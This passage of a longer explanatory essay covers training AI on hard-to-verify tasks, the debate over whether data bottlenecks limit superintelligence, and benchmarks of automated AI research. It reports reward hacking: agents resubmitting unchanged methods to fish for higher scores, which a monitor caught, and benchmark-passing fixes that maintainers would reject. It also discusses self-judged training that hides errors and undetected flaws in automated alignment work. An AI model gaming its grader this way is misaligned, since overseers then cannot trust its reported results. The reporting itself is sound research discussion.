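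Motwani and colleagues kept the process going for longer with fiction writing. A frozen copy of a small model compared pairs of stories on one criterion, such as plot. Training on a single criterion made the stories better overall for about 100 steps and then worse, so the researchers added a new criterion every 100 steps. The stories were still improving after 1,000 steps, whereas improvement with a fixed rubric levelled off within a few hundred. Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to those of the original model 70.5% of the time.

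This is good evidence that a model can improve at a matter of taste without human ratings of its work. But people wrote the criteria, so some of the judgement was still human. The improvement was modest by one measure. The original 4-billion-parameter model won 1.8% of comparisons against an ordinary 14-billion-parameter model from the same family, and the trained one won 27.9%.

Training a model on its own judgements can fail to improve its accuracy and also make its mistakes harder to detect. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a small model answered school maths problems, judged its answers and trained on those verdicts. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Judges from other model families also accepted more of the new mistakes, and a panel of three that had to be unanimous still accepted 55% of them.

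When the judge worked out its own answer before grading, the share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 71.9% to 1.2%. This method requires a judge that can solve the problem and a definite answer to compare, so it doesn't extend to essays. Zhou also made the overrating unusually severe by preventing the model from reasoning before it answered. When the model could reason, the judge overrated it by only about 9 percentage points.

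A model can also pick up its judge's blind spots and make them worse. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reports 814 training runs in which small models had to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". One judge was slightly less confident about the capitals of countries that no longer exist. Because its pass mark was strict, it rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers about them in training. The trained model then answered "I don't know" for 98% of the other such capitals it could previously name, including that of the Roman Empire. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it got 94% right, so it hadn't forgotten them.

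A majority vote of five judges barely helped, because the judges shared the doubt. Knowledge of individual answers, by contrast, hardly carried over. Even a grader that had the right answers corrected only about one new answer in a hundred. A bias in taste could carry over as the doubt did, so a judge that slightly undervalues unrhymed poems might train a model to stop writing them.

When a model grades its own answers, supplying some trusted answers can stop training from collapsing. Gupta and Joshi cite a run that graded the model's answers against its own majority answer. The share of scores that were correct fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the training score kept rising. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), supplying true answers for 1% of the problems prevented a similar collapse. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, answers to 20% of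 the problems prevented collapse if the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not if they chose at random.

### Checks learned from failures

VeriHarness helps a model find errors it would otherwise overlook in its own work. The same model does the work and checks it, but the checker can open source files, redo calculations and consult a library of short written procedures. The model first makes ten attempts at a task. One copy then investigates the claims that differ between attempts, and another looks for errors in the claims they share. A third picks the best attempt and corrects it. With a library written by people, this method raised Claude Opus 4.8's average score on five office-work benchmarks by 6.4 points over a single attempt.

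Zhang and colleagues then had the model write the library itself, from scratch. The model read its failures on a set of development tasks and the benchmark grader's verdict on each item, then proposed new checking procedures. A new library replaced the old one only if it did at least as well on those tasks. The researchers tested the final library on separate tasks, for which the checker had no grader, reference answers or rubrics. Compared with an empty library, it raised the score by 11.0 points on APEX-Agents, which covers banking, law and consulting, and by 5.7 points on SpreadsheetBench 2, which covers business spreadsheets. It also beat the human-written library.

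The learned procedures are specific. In one, the checker reads the period in a growth rate's label and makes sure the formula uses the same years. On both benchmarks, the model also learned not to treat a recalculation as confirmation just because it matched the other attempts.

However, the model's parameters did not change, so without the library it would be no better than before. Zhang and colleagues suggest training a model on the records of these checks, but they haven't tried it. Choosing the best of the ten attempts cost about $4 per task with Claude Opus 4.8, not counting the attempts themselves. The learning also depended on a trusted grader for the development tasks, so the experiment offers a valuable way to get more out of expert grading but doesn't remove the need for it.

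### Three kinds of unverifiable task

People call a task unverifiable for different reasons, and the substitutes help with some much more than with others.

Some tasks are hard to grade only because checking them is expensive. An expert can tell whether a legal memo or a medical answer is good, but charges too much to grade thousands of attempts. Checkable parts, reference answers and rubrics all work for these tasks, because they can approximate a fairly definite standard and a developer can pay experts to grade a small sample and catch over-optimisation. Reward models and self-judgement can supplement these methods but are easier to exploit. Much office work is like this, so the lack of an automatic grader is a weaker objection to premise 2 than it first appears.

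On other tasks, people disagree about what is good. Reward models and pairwise comparisons suit these tasks best because they need only preferences. In Motwani and colleagues' fiction experiment, replacing comparisons with absolute scores cut the win rate over the original model from 73.9% to 55.7%. On HealthBench, where the criteria are more factual, the same change reduced the improvement only from 14.6% to 13.4%.

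A score based on many people's preferences is a kind of average. If 60% of readers like plain prose and 40% like ornate prose, a model trained to win as many comparisons as possible will write plainly for everyone, unless it has information about who is reading. This matters more in ethics, where a rubric can test whether an answer follows a stated moral code but not whether the code is right. The developer therefore has to decide whose judgement the score should represent.

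The substitutes work least well on tasks that fail Wei's condition of speed, such as choosing a company's strategy or a drug to develop. A rubric can check whether a plan considers the obvious risks, and a reward model can predict whether experts will like it, but experts are often wrong about which plans will work. A model can also practise on past decisions with the outcome hidden, using the real outcome as the reference answer. This helps only where people have made many similar decisions and recorded the results, and the records seldom show what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

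## Whether practice inside a data centre is enough

For most kinds of work, nobody has kept the records a model would need for practice. Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that this will stop AI from becoming superintelligent in most fields while it stays inside a data centre. Reed, a former researcher at the policy institute GovAI, doubts neither that AI will automate AI research nor that superintelligence is possible. But Reed thinks an AI improving itself in isolation would not learn to cure Alzheimer's disease or manage a large company. The argument runs as follows:

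- Nobody, human or machine, gets good at most tasks without practising them.
- AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most tasks outside programming.
- A method that learns more from each example doesn't help where there are no examples.
- Simulations can't supply the examples. An AI that doesn't yet understand a task can't tell whether its simulation is accurate, and some of the facts it needs don't exist until people make choices in a real market.

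Reed concludes that superintelligence outside programming has to wait until businesses use AI widely and share the results. Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. An isolated AI with only benchmarks to aim at would raise its scores and merely appear to approach superintelligence, much as models passed SWE-bench tests with fixes that maintainers would reject.

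The evidence is mixed on whether practice inside a data centre is enough. Reed points to Mechanize's account of building environments one at a time, and says that if reinforcement learning generalised well, AI companies would have shown it by now. Xi and colleagues measured an average transfer ratio of 0.08 between text environments, which is consistent with this view. GPT-6 Astra's scores on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, which came out four months after Reed's essay, don't fit it well unless OpenAI had trained the model on similar games.

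### Writing about a task and records of doing it

Reed compares how companies train language models for most tasks to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. A model that learns to predict sentences like "White has seized the initiative" learns what commentators tend to say. Game records list every move and the result, so a model can learn from them which moves tend to win.

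Programming is the main exception, because a model that correctly predicts the rest of a program has written it. The same is largely true of mathematical proofs, so the mathematical results of 2026 aren't evidence against Reed's view. But a president's biography describes election campaigns, and Reed doubts that predicting every word of the biography would help anybody win an election.

| Task | Writing about it | Record of doing it | Result that could grade it |
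|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Commentary, opening guides | Lists of moves | Win, draw or loss, at the end of the game |
| Programming | Tutorials, forum answers | Code and its history of changes | Tests, within minutes |
| Raising money from investors | Memoirs, advice | Private emails and meetings | Whether the deal closes, after months |
| Choosing a military drone | News reports, sales brochures | Flight and damage logs that armies keep | Performance in combat |

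Reed's own example, AlphaZero, shows that records aren't always necessary, since it learned entirely from games against itself. It trained for four hours on chess, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article about the dispute. A model needs to be able to make attempts and find out how they turned out. Records help where it can't, but most are incomplete. A bank may have thousands of finished financial models and no record of the steps that produced any of them.

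### Learning a job from few examples

Reed guesses that if the internet had never existed, AI would have needed tens of billions of hours of human labour to get as good at programming as it is now. Even 10 billion hours is five million years of full-time work, at 2,000 hours a year. Reed thinks AI companies face this lack of data for most other tasks.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) is the most detailed reply to arguments of this kind. Forethought, a research organisation, agrees that today's methods need far too much data to automate the whole economy. It expects automated AI researchers to start by designing a method that learns as efficiently as people do, and companies to collect most of the real data after that. If 1,000 people in one job wore cameras and recorded their screens for four months, they would provide

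1,000 × 4 / 12 ≈ 333 years

of experience. Covering a thousand occupations would take a million people. If an AI company paid each of them $5,000, the recordings would cost $5 billion, less than half of the $12 billion estimated earlier for 100 hand-built environments per task.

Forethought's plan depends heavily on the new method. Going by the two guesses, the method would have to learn a job from about 15,000 times less experience than Reed thinks programming would have taken. The human brain suggests that this is possible. A person hears and reads perhaps 300 million words by the age of 20, roughly 30,000 times fewer than the 10 trillion tokens in Ord's estimate for GPT-4. But AI researchers might not find such a method quickly. Reed cites Anson Ho and Beren Millidge, who attribute most past gains in training efficiency to better data, not better algorithms. Forethought also says it is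 unclear how much language models have improved at learning from less data.

Reed doubts that researchers in a data centre could even recognise a good learning method without a realistic range of problems to test it on. Forethought replies that learning methods carry over to new fields much better than trained networks do. The AlphaZero method worked for both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess can't play Go. The Transformer, the network design behind language models, was developed for text but also works for images, sound and robots. Human learning evolved for life on the savanna, and people now use it for string theory. Forethought therefore suggests developing a method on code and mathematics, testing it on tasks such as World of Warcraft, accounting software, government computer systems and a few real-world tasks, and repeating this until a method works on all of them.

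These examples are good evidence that a learning method can work in a new field, but most don't show that it will need little data there. AlphaZero played millions of games to learn Go, and image transformers usually train on millions of images. Only the human example combines breadth with efficiency. In Transformer's version, a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, many orders of magnitude less practice than Waymo's self-driving cars needed. But the teenager has already spent almost 90,000 waking hours seeing, moving about and watching other people. Broad experience evidently makes a new skill much easier to learn, as Forethought hopes, but all of the teenager's experience came from the real world.

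Recordings also omit any result that appears after they end, and no learning method can remove this limit. Recording a thousand managers for four months would provide 333 years of management, but it could not show both a decision and its result if the result took more than four months to appear. Reed told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, the first round of training would fail, and that such setbacks could add several years. Forethought thinks data problems are unlikely to more than double the length of the rapid phase of AI research, but accepts that they might significantly delay its start.

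### Where simulation has worked

Some simulations are accurate enough to teach skills that work outside them. In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Elia Kaufmann and colleagues described Swift, a racing drone that learned to fly by reinforcement learning in a simulator. The training took less than an hour on one desktop computer. Swift then raced three human champions around a real course, winning 15 of 25 races and setting the fastest time by about half a second.

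The original simulator was not accurate enough for this. The researchers flew the drone on the real course and measured how far its motion and its estimates of its position differed from the simulator's predictions. They added these errors to the simulator and trained the drone a little more. A small amount of real flying showed them where the simulator was wrong, so they didn't have to know in advance whether it was accurate.

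Developers can also vary the properties of a simulation that they are unsure of. In 2019 OpenAI trained a neural network to turn a Rubik's cube with a robot hand. It practised for the equivalent of about 13,000 years in simulated worlds that differed in cube size, friction and other properties. A network that works in all of these worlds has a good chance of working in the real one too. The real hand succeeded 60% of the time on moderately scrambled cubes, but only 20% of the time on the hardest ones.

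Reed's premise about simulation is therefore too strong as it stands, though both projects still needed real-world tests to find out how good their simulations were. They also dealt with physical objects, which don't change their behaviour to outwit anyone, whereas self-driving cars have to share the road with people. Transformer cites a study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of why self-driving has taken decades when AlphaZero took hours. Safety and other practical considerations limited how quickly developers could learn from each version.

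Reed also loses to other people at Twilight Imperium, a board game of alliances and trade that takes about twelve hours. Reed plans for weeks beforehand, but the plans are useless within minutes. Meta's program Cicero gives a rough idea of what a machine needs to play such a game well. It played Diplomacy, in which players negotiate by private message. Cicero practised against itself, but Meta also trained it on about 40,000 past games, including the players' messages, because a program trained only against copies of itself may predict moves that no person would make. In 40 online games in 2022, Cicero ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than once. Meta needed human records to make the practice useful against people, but tens of thousands of games were enough.

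### Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge

Reed's more speculative objection is that some of the necessary data doesn't exist anywhere yet. The idea comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that central planners can never gather all the knowledge an economy runs on. Much of it is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". A mechanic knows which machine sticks in wet weather, and a shopkeeper knows which customers pay late. Such knowledge changes constantly, and people can't put all of it into words.

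Prices let people respond to facts they don't know. Acemoglu (2023) recalls Hayek's example of tin. When tin becomes scarcer, its price rises and users economise without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has invented a new use for it. Acemoglu also notes Hayek's claim that markets are better at discovering, or even producing, new signals of this sort.

The AI company Thinking Machines accepts the comparison with central planning. It argues that planning fails because productive knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting", and that a centralised intelligence faces the same difficulty (quoted by the economics blogger DBx, 2026).

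An AI company could gather the mechanic's sort of knowledge by putting a copy of its model in every workshop. This would be expensive, but the facts already exist. Nobody can look up how many people will buy a new kind of product before it goes on sale. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* lists several replies to Hayek, including that AI could simulate competition without running it, and objects that many of them ignore the differences between kinds of knowledge. Simulated customers can have only the preferences that a developer gives them or infers from past behaviour. Those preferences may be enough to predict demand for a new flavour of crisps, but they are a poor guide to demand for a product unlike anything on sale.

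The same limit applies to people. A company founder who has to launch a product to learn whether it will sell can still be very good at choosing what to launch and interpreting the first results. An AI might know no more than the founder about the market on its first day but be much better at running cheap trials. Hayek's argument strongly supports the claim that an isolated AI would not have the right answers ready, but only weakly supports the claim that it would lack the skill to find them. Hayek was also writing about replacing the market, whereas an AI that buys and sells in one can see prices like everyone else.

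### Data from deployment

Progress could be fast even if Reed is right, because deployment may already be supplying the data. More than a billion people use AI, and the companies can see much of what they do with it. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyses 207,000 research sessions. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyses more than half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists followed up about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, checks or revisions. A follow-up often shows what was wrong with the answer, and a developer could train on that.

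But this data is most plentiful for tasks that consist of text. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages in the ChatGPT study. A chemist who asks for a procedure may never tell the model whether the reaction worked. AI companies also can't train on everything they see. Forethought notes that promising never to train on a customer's data is currently the best way to sell AI to businesses.

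Forethought expects firms to change their minds once their data is worth more. An AI company could pay a firm more than all its expected profits, or train a private version of the model that only that firm can use. Once one firm in a competitive industry adopts AI, its rivals will find it hard to hold out. Forethought guesses that AI will learn to do most of the work in such industries within a year of the rapid phase of AI research. It acknowledges that employees might resist being replaced and some chief executives might refuse to sell. Reed thinks the owners of such data have far more power than they realise and should use it.

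One weakness of Reed's position is that it counts so much as contact with the economy. In a footnote, Reed allows that an AI company could build its own factories and have the workers wear cameras and motion sensors, but says this would still tie progress to the real economy. By that definition, Forethought's four months of recordings would also count. The two sides would then agree that AI needs real data and disagree about whether collecting it takes months or years, which is roughly how Transformer describes the dispute.

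An AI also doesn't have to master every field to transform many of them, because it could change a field it hasn't mastered by writing its software or solving its mathematical problems. Reed's conclusion is about superintelligence in all fields, and it exempts programming and some marketing, communications and legal work. A system could meet OpenAI's definition of AGI without being able to win an election or raise money from investors.

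### Where the delay moves in science

AI is already speeding up scientists' thinking more than their testing. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said that over the previous two years their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as physical experiments or data collection.

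In a random sample of this size, the 16-point difference between growing and shrinking backlogs would have a margin of error of about 6 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the researchers recruited people through online panels, and Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that frequent AI users may be over-represented. Hall also reports that 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the time they save checking its output.

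The delay depends on the field. A mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, but a biologist has to make a protein and test it in a living system. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that computational fields can do the whole cycle digitally. Close to a third of respondents in the physical sciences and engineering said that experiments or data collection held them up, compared with nearly a quarter of all respondents. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that automated laboratories could let AI run some physical experiments much as a program calls a service. The Stanford scientist James Zou says in Hall's article that such laboratories have so far mostly handled certain chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

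Discoveries can increase even while the backlog of untested hypotheses grows. Suppose a laboratory can test 8 hypotheses a month, and 1 in 10 is right. If AI raises the number of new hypotheses from 10 to 20 a month, the backlog grows by 12 a month instead of 2, and the laboratory still makes 0.8 discoveries a month. If AI also helps choose which hypotheses to test, so that 1 in 5 tested is right, discoveries double to 1.6 a month with no extra experiments. Codreanu told Gamble that the study did not measure the quality of the hypotheses, so it can't show which of these two cases is happening.

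The survey supports Reed's view that the real world limits the pace of progress, at least for getting results. It is much weaker evidence about how AI learns, because its questions were about how people use existing models. An AI could be better than any biologist at designing experiments and still have to wait for the mice to age. Forethought's view also allows for this kind of delay.

### Observations that would favour each side

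The most useful measure would be the number of real examples each new model needs to learn an unfamiliar job. People outside the AI companies could choose the jobs, keep them out of training and judge the work by its results. Forethought's case would be much stronger if the number fell steeply with each generation, especially in jobs that involve dealing with people. It would be stronger still if the improvement came from a learning method that researchers had developed entirely on code and mathematics.

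Reed's case would be stronger if benchmark scores kept rising while the number barely changed, or if models improved in each field only after firms in that field began sharing their records. Reed's view also implies that AI would not greatly reduce the number of experiments per scientific discovery until it had learned from many experiments in the same field.

One way to test the two views would be to measure how much data a model needed from a tenth hospital after learning from nine others. If it needed only a few days of corrections, as a newly hired doctor might, Forethought would be right about that kind of work. If it needed as much as it had needed from the first, even a very capable AI would have to learn each workplace almost from scratch. High prices for company data would not favour either side, because both expect AI companies to want the data.

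## AI research as a graded task

AI research avoids most of the difficulties that Reed sees in other fields. Researchers work by writing and running code, experiments run inside the data centre, and the companies that want to automate the work already own the records of it. But premise 4 holds only if a grader can score a model's attempts at research, and some parts of the work are much easier to score than others.

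| Part of the work | Possible grader | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Making code faster | A clock, plus tests that the output is still right | The tests may miss errors |
| Running a specified experiment | Comparison with a known result | Someone must have run it already |
| Monitoring a training run | Logs of past runs, with the ending hidden | Serious failures are rare |
| Choosing what to try | The result of trying it | Large experiments cost too much to repeat |
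| Deciding what counts as better | Experts' opinions, or events years later | Experts disagree, and years are slow |

### Work with a fixed target

Every time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

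Anthropic warns against reading this as a speedup in real training, because the result depends on how inefficient the starting code is. Code that uses 1% of a chip's capacity could become up to 100 times as fast, while code that already uses half can at most double in speed. A laboratory's engineers have presumably already removed much of the waste from the code that trains its largest models. The comparisons between models, and between models and people, are more informative than the number 52.

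Models have also become good at repeating experiments. In CORE-Bench, a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic, success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to nearly 100% fifteen months later.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how the company's agents did on messier, everyday research tasks that its own researchers gave them. Without human intervention, the agents completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%.

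Success varied widely with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for inference code, the software that serves a finished model to its users. The low figure is surprising because inference code seems easy to grade by whether it produces the right output quickly. Perhaps the tests miss much of what matters when a system serves millions of people at once, or perhaps OpenAI has trained its models less on this kind of code. Either way, models aren't necessarily already good at a task just because it seems easy to grade.

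OpenAI's researchers also changed what they delegated during the year, which could explain part of the improvement. If half the delegated tasks were monitoring and half were inference code, agents would complete 52% of them at the rates above. If researchers then learned to hand over three monitoring tasks for every coding task, the rate would rise to about 66% without any improvement in the model.

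People still guided much of the agents' work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, which covers OpenAI's figures up to September, reports that more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning was only a small part of what the agents did.

Anthropic measures the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the 26% figure. The figure can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%, which is a success rate on tasks that people chose to delegate.

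### Searching for a better method

In the tasks above, someone else has usually decided what to do. A harder kind of research task gives the model a goal and a way to measure progress, and lets it choose the method.

Anthropic tested AI research as a graded task using weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* connects this problem to the question of how people could oversee AI smarter than themselves. The score is the share of the gap closed between how well the weaker model does alone and how well the stronger one does after training on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing.

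The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. The score may have been accurate for the small models but a poor guide to results on the larger ones.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a broader experiment on ten unwanted behaviours that already have benchmarks, such as deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for a training method that would reduce it in a small open model. For up to 48 hours, each agent repeatedly proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and shared the scores with the other agents.

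For each of three to five benchmarks, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero, so a method had to help on every benchmark. The evaluator also disqualified methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. For all ten behaviours, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents never saw.

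Chen and colleagues compared these methods with ideas from 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. On all seven behaviours that the researchers worked on, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

The comparison favoured the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers submitted an idea and could not revise it after seeing a score, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored methods and so partly reflects luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and the random error in each score had a standard deviation of 2 points, the best would score about 5 points above average. The results on the unseen benchmark show that the gains were real, but not how the researchers would have done with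 150 tries.

Some agents tried to exploit random variation in their scores. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score. Random grading errors mostly average out in ordinary reinforcement learning, but they do more harm when an agent can request unlimited scores and keep the highest. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from a cheating attempt.

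In the part of the study closest to recursive self-improvement, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This early version had not yet had most of its alignment training (training in how it should behave). Sonnet could write training data but not change the training method. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it produced a version that scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the model that Anthropic released. But Sonnet was aiming at that audit, whereas Anthropic's training had to cover much more than those ten behaviours.

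### How far agents get, and compared with whom

Two recent benchmarks test this kind of open-ended search on AI research in general, and at first sight they give opposite answers.

*Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes 45 tasks that about 60 AI researchers wrote for the company Scale AI. The tasks cover ten areas, including choosing training data, designing models and building evaluators. An agent gets a working baseline and up to 12 hours on an H100, a powerful Nvidia chip. It can check its work on a validation test any number of times, but its final score comes from a hidden test. As in the study by Chen and colleagues, the score is the share of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score that the agent closes. If the baseline solves 11% of problems and the agent's version solves 74%, the agent has closed 63 of 89 points, or 71%.

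The best of 13 models, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7% of the distance on average, and Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4%. No model averaged more than 6.2% on pre-training tasks. Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement has not arrived. They blame the agents' behaviour as well as their limited technical skill, because agents stop early, test the wrong ideas and take shortcuts.

A score of 29.7% is better than it sounds, because the top of the scale is a theoretical best, such as zero loss, that may be out of anyone's reach. For a language model, zero loss would mean predicting every piece of text with complete certainty. Suppose a baseline has a loss of 3.0 and the best model trainable in the time allowed would have a loss of 2.7. An agent that found that model would close only 10% of the distance to zero, so a score of 6.2% on such a task could be respectable or poor. Scale AI also kept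 only tasks that were still hard for leading models, which lowers the scores.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, compared models with 24 human experts. They wanted to measure how well each chose experiments, separately from programming skill, so they divided the work between two agents. The model under test describes an experiment in words. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one H100 GPU and reports the results. The first model then decides what to try next, and the cycle repeats until it has used 40 hours of GPU time. The experts worked under the same rules, with the same agent writing their code.

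The main result is a compute multiplier:

chip-hours the expert needs / chip-hours the model needs to reach the same score.

If an expert takes 40 hours and a model takes 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, had a multiplier of 2.3, measured against the best human attempt at each task. The benchmark has eight tasks, but Opus 5.5 refused one, so its figure covers seven. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the advantage could be small. A run cost about a thirtieth as much as a human attempt.

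Models have recently improved much more in speed than in the quality of their final results. Since December 2025, the multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months. Their final scores relative to the expert's, regardless of how much computing they used, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration.

The two benchmarks are compatible, because RSI Bench measures distance from perfection and TasteVal measures distance from an expert. A model can outperform most researchers on a problem while both it and they remain far from the theoretical limit. The comparison with people matters more for judging whether AI can take over the work.

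Both benchmarks also support premise 4 by showing that developers can build automatic graders for one kind of research judgement: choosing the next experiment when the problem and the measure of success are fixed. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks for their quick feedback and easily verified results, and neither benchmark tests whether a model can find a problem worth solving.

### Judging an idea before trying it

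When an experiment takes 30 minutes, a model can run it to test whether an idea is good. Researchers also have to choose between ideas that would each take months to test, and there is much weaker evidence that models can make those choices well.

In the test of 129 wrong turns described earlier, Anthropic's best model suggested a better next step than the researcher's 64% of the time, but even an ordinary suggestion had a fair chance of beating a wrong turn. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If nine in ten of a researcher's decisions are strong, a model with these two rates would have the better suggestion about 24% of the time. Such a model might be a useful adviser if the researcher can tell which suggestions to take.

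*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. No experiment had settled which proposals were better, so the study used the preferences of experienced researchers as the answer key. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the key on 60% of 92 pairs. The estimated figure for other human researchers was 77%. None of the other models did clearly better than a coin toss. The lowest score was about 41%, but chance alone can easily produce anything from 40% to 60% on 92 pairs. A score below half therefore doesn't show that a model has bad taste.

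The 77% describes the clearest cases, because the benchmark requires the two proposals' scores to differ by at least 2 points. Baig and colleagues had ten researchers score proposals from 1 to 5, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. Before the discussion, the researchers barely agreed on an ordinary pair of proposals, with one researcher's preference matching another's only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after the discussion, counting only judgements that a researcher felt strongly confident about.

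How often researchers agree affects how fast a model could learn from such preferences. Suppose that each pair has a right answer, and that all researchers are equally accurate and make independent mistakes. Two of them will agree 53% of the time if each is right about 62% of the time, and 77% of the time if each is right about 87% of the time. By the formula for grader errors given earlier, J is about 0.24 for the raw preferences and 0.73 for the filtered ones. A model would learn about three times as fast from the filtered preferences, but even the raw ones would carry some signal. But if the researchers share a mistaken belief because it is fashionable, their errors are not independent, and a model would learn that belief too.

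On LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models could not search the web. More thinking helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest.

Some of the models' mistakes also look fixable. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points. The models also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points, but they tested this on only 18 pairs.

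A deeper problem is that experts can be wrong, so a model with better judgement than theirs would lose marks when it disagreed with them. *TastyBench* used a different proxy, the rate at which a paper gathers citations, and found models poor at predicting it. But citations also reflect fashion and how well known the researchers are, and the benchmark's creators suspect that the measure is flawed.

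*IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025, had them propose new work, and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers from 2026. As a group, the models chose much the same tasks and methods as people did, but they rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. Expert reviewers who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals furthest below the human papers on expected success, and rated the ideas that no human paper shared lowest of all. This is some evidence that the models' unusual ideas were worse and not just unfamiliar, though it isn't proof, because the reviewers were also predicting success.

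### Deciding what counts as better

Every success described so far relied on people to decide what to measure. This was a large part of the work in the study by Chen and colleagues. When their agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise to others, but it did when people had assembled several benchmarks that tested the same behaviour in different ways. There is no benchmark for a failure that nobody has noticed yet, so the agents have nothing to optimise.

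An agent could propose its own benchmarks, but then something has to grade those. Grading is hardest where a wrong answer looks convincing. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, consider a chain of AI systems in which each helps make the next one safe. Even if none of them tries to sabotage the work, the research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Developers would then wrongly believe that the next system was safe. A failure that everyone recognises is less dangerous, because people know to keep working.

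A new training method can also raise benchmark scores without making a model more useful. This should be easier to notice than an error about safety, because customers will eventually complain. A safety error may go unnoticed until the system faces a situation that nobody tested. Automated research could therefore improve AI capabilities faster than it improves people's grounds for trusting the systems.

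### Whether judgement is one more skill

Anthropic gives two replies to the objection that AI still lacks the judgement that matters most. The first is that progress rarely depends on brilliant ideas. Advances like the Transformer arrive years apart, and in between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. The second is that research taste may be another ability that models lack for a time and then acquire, as they did with explaining jokes. But Anthropic also allows that more data and computing might not supply what separates a great researcher from a competent one.

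The first reply works well where experiments are quick and need little compute, because many attempts can make up for poor judgement. Suppose that 10% of an expert's ideas work but only 2% of an agent's. An agent that tries 150 ideas has about a 95% chance of at least one success, compared with 10% for an expert who tries one. If each idea needs a month on thousands of chips and the agent can try only five, its chance falls to about 10%, while an expert with five tries would have about a 41% chance. Judgement therefore matters most when experiments take too much time or compute to repeat many times.

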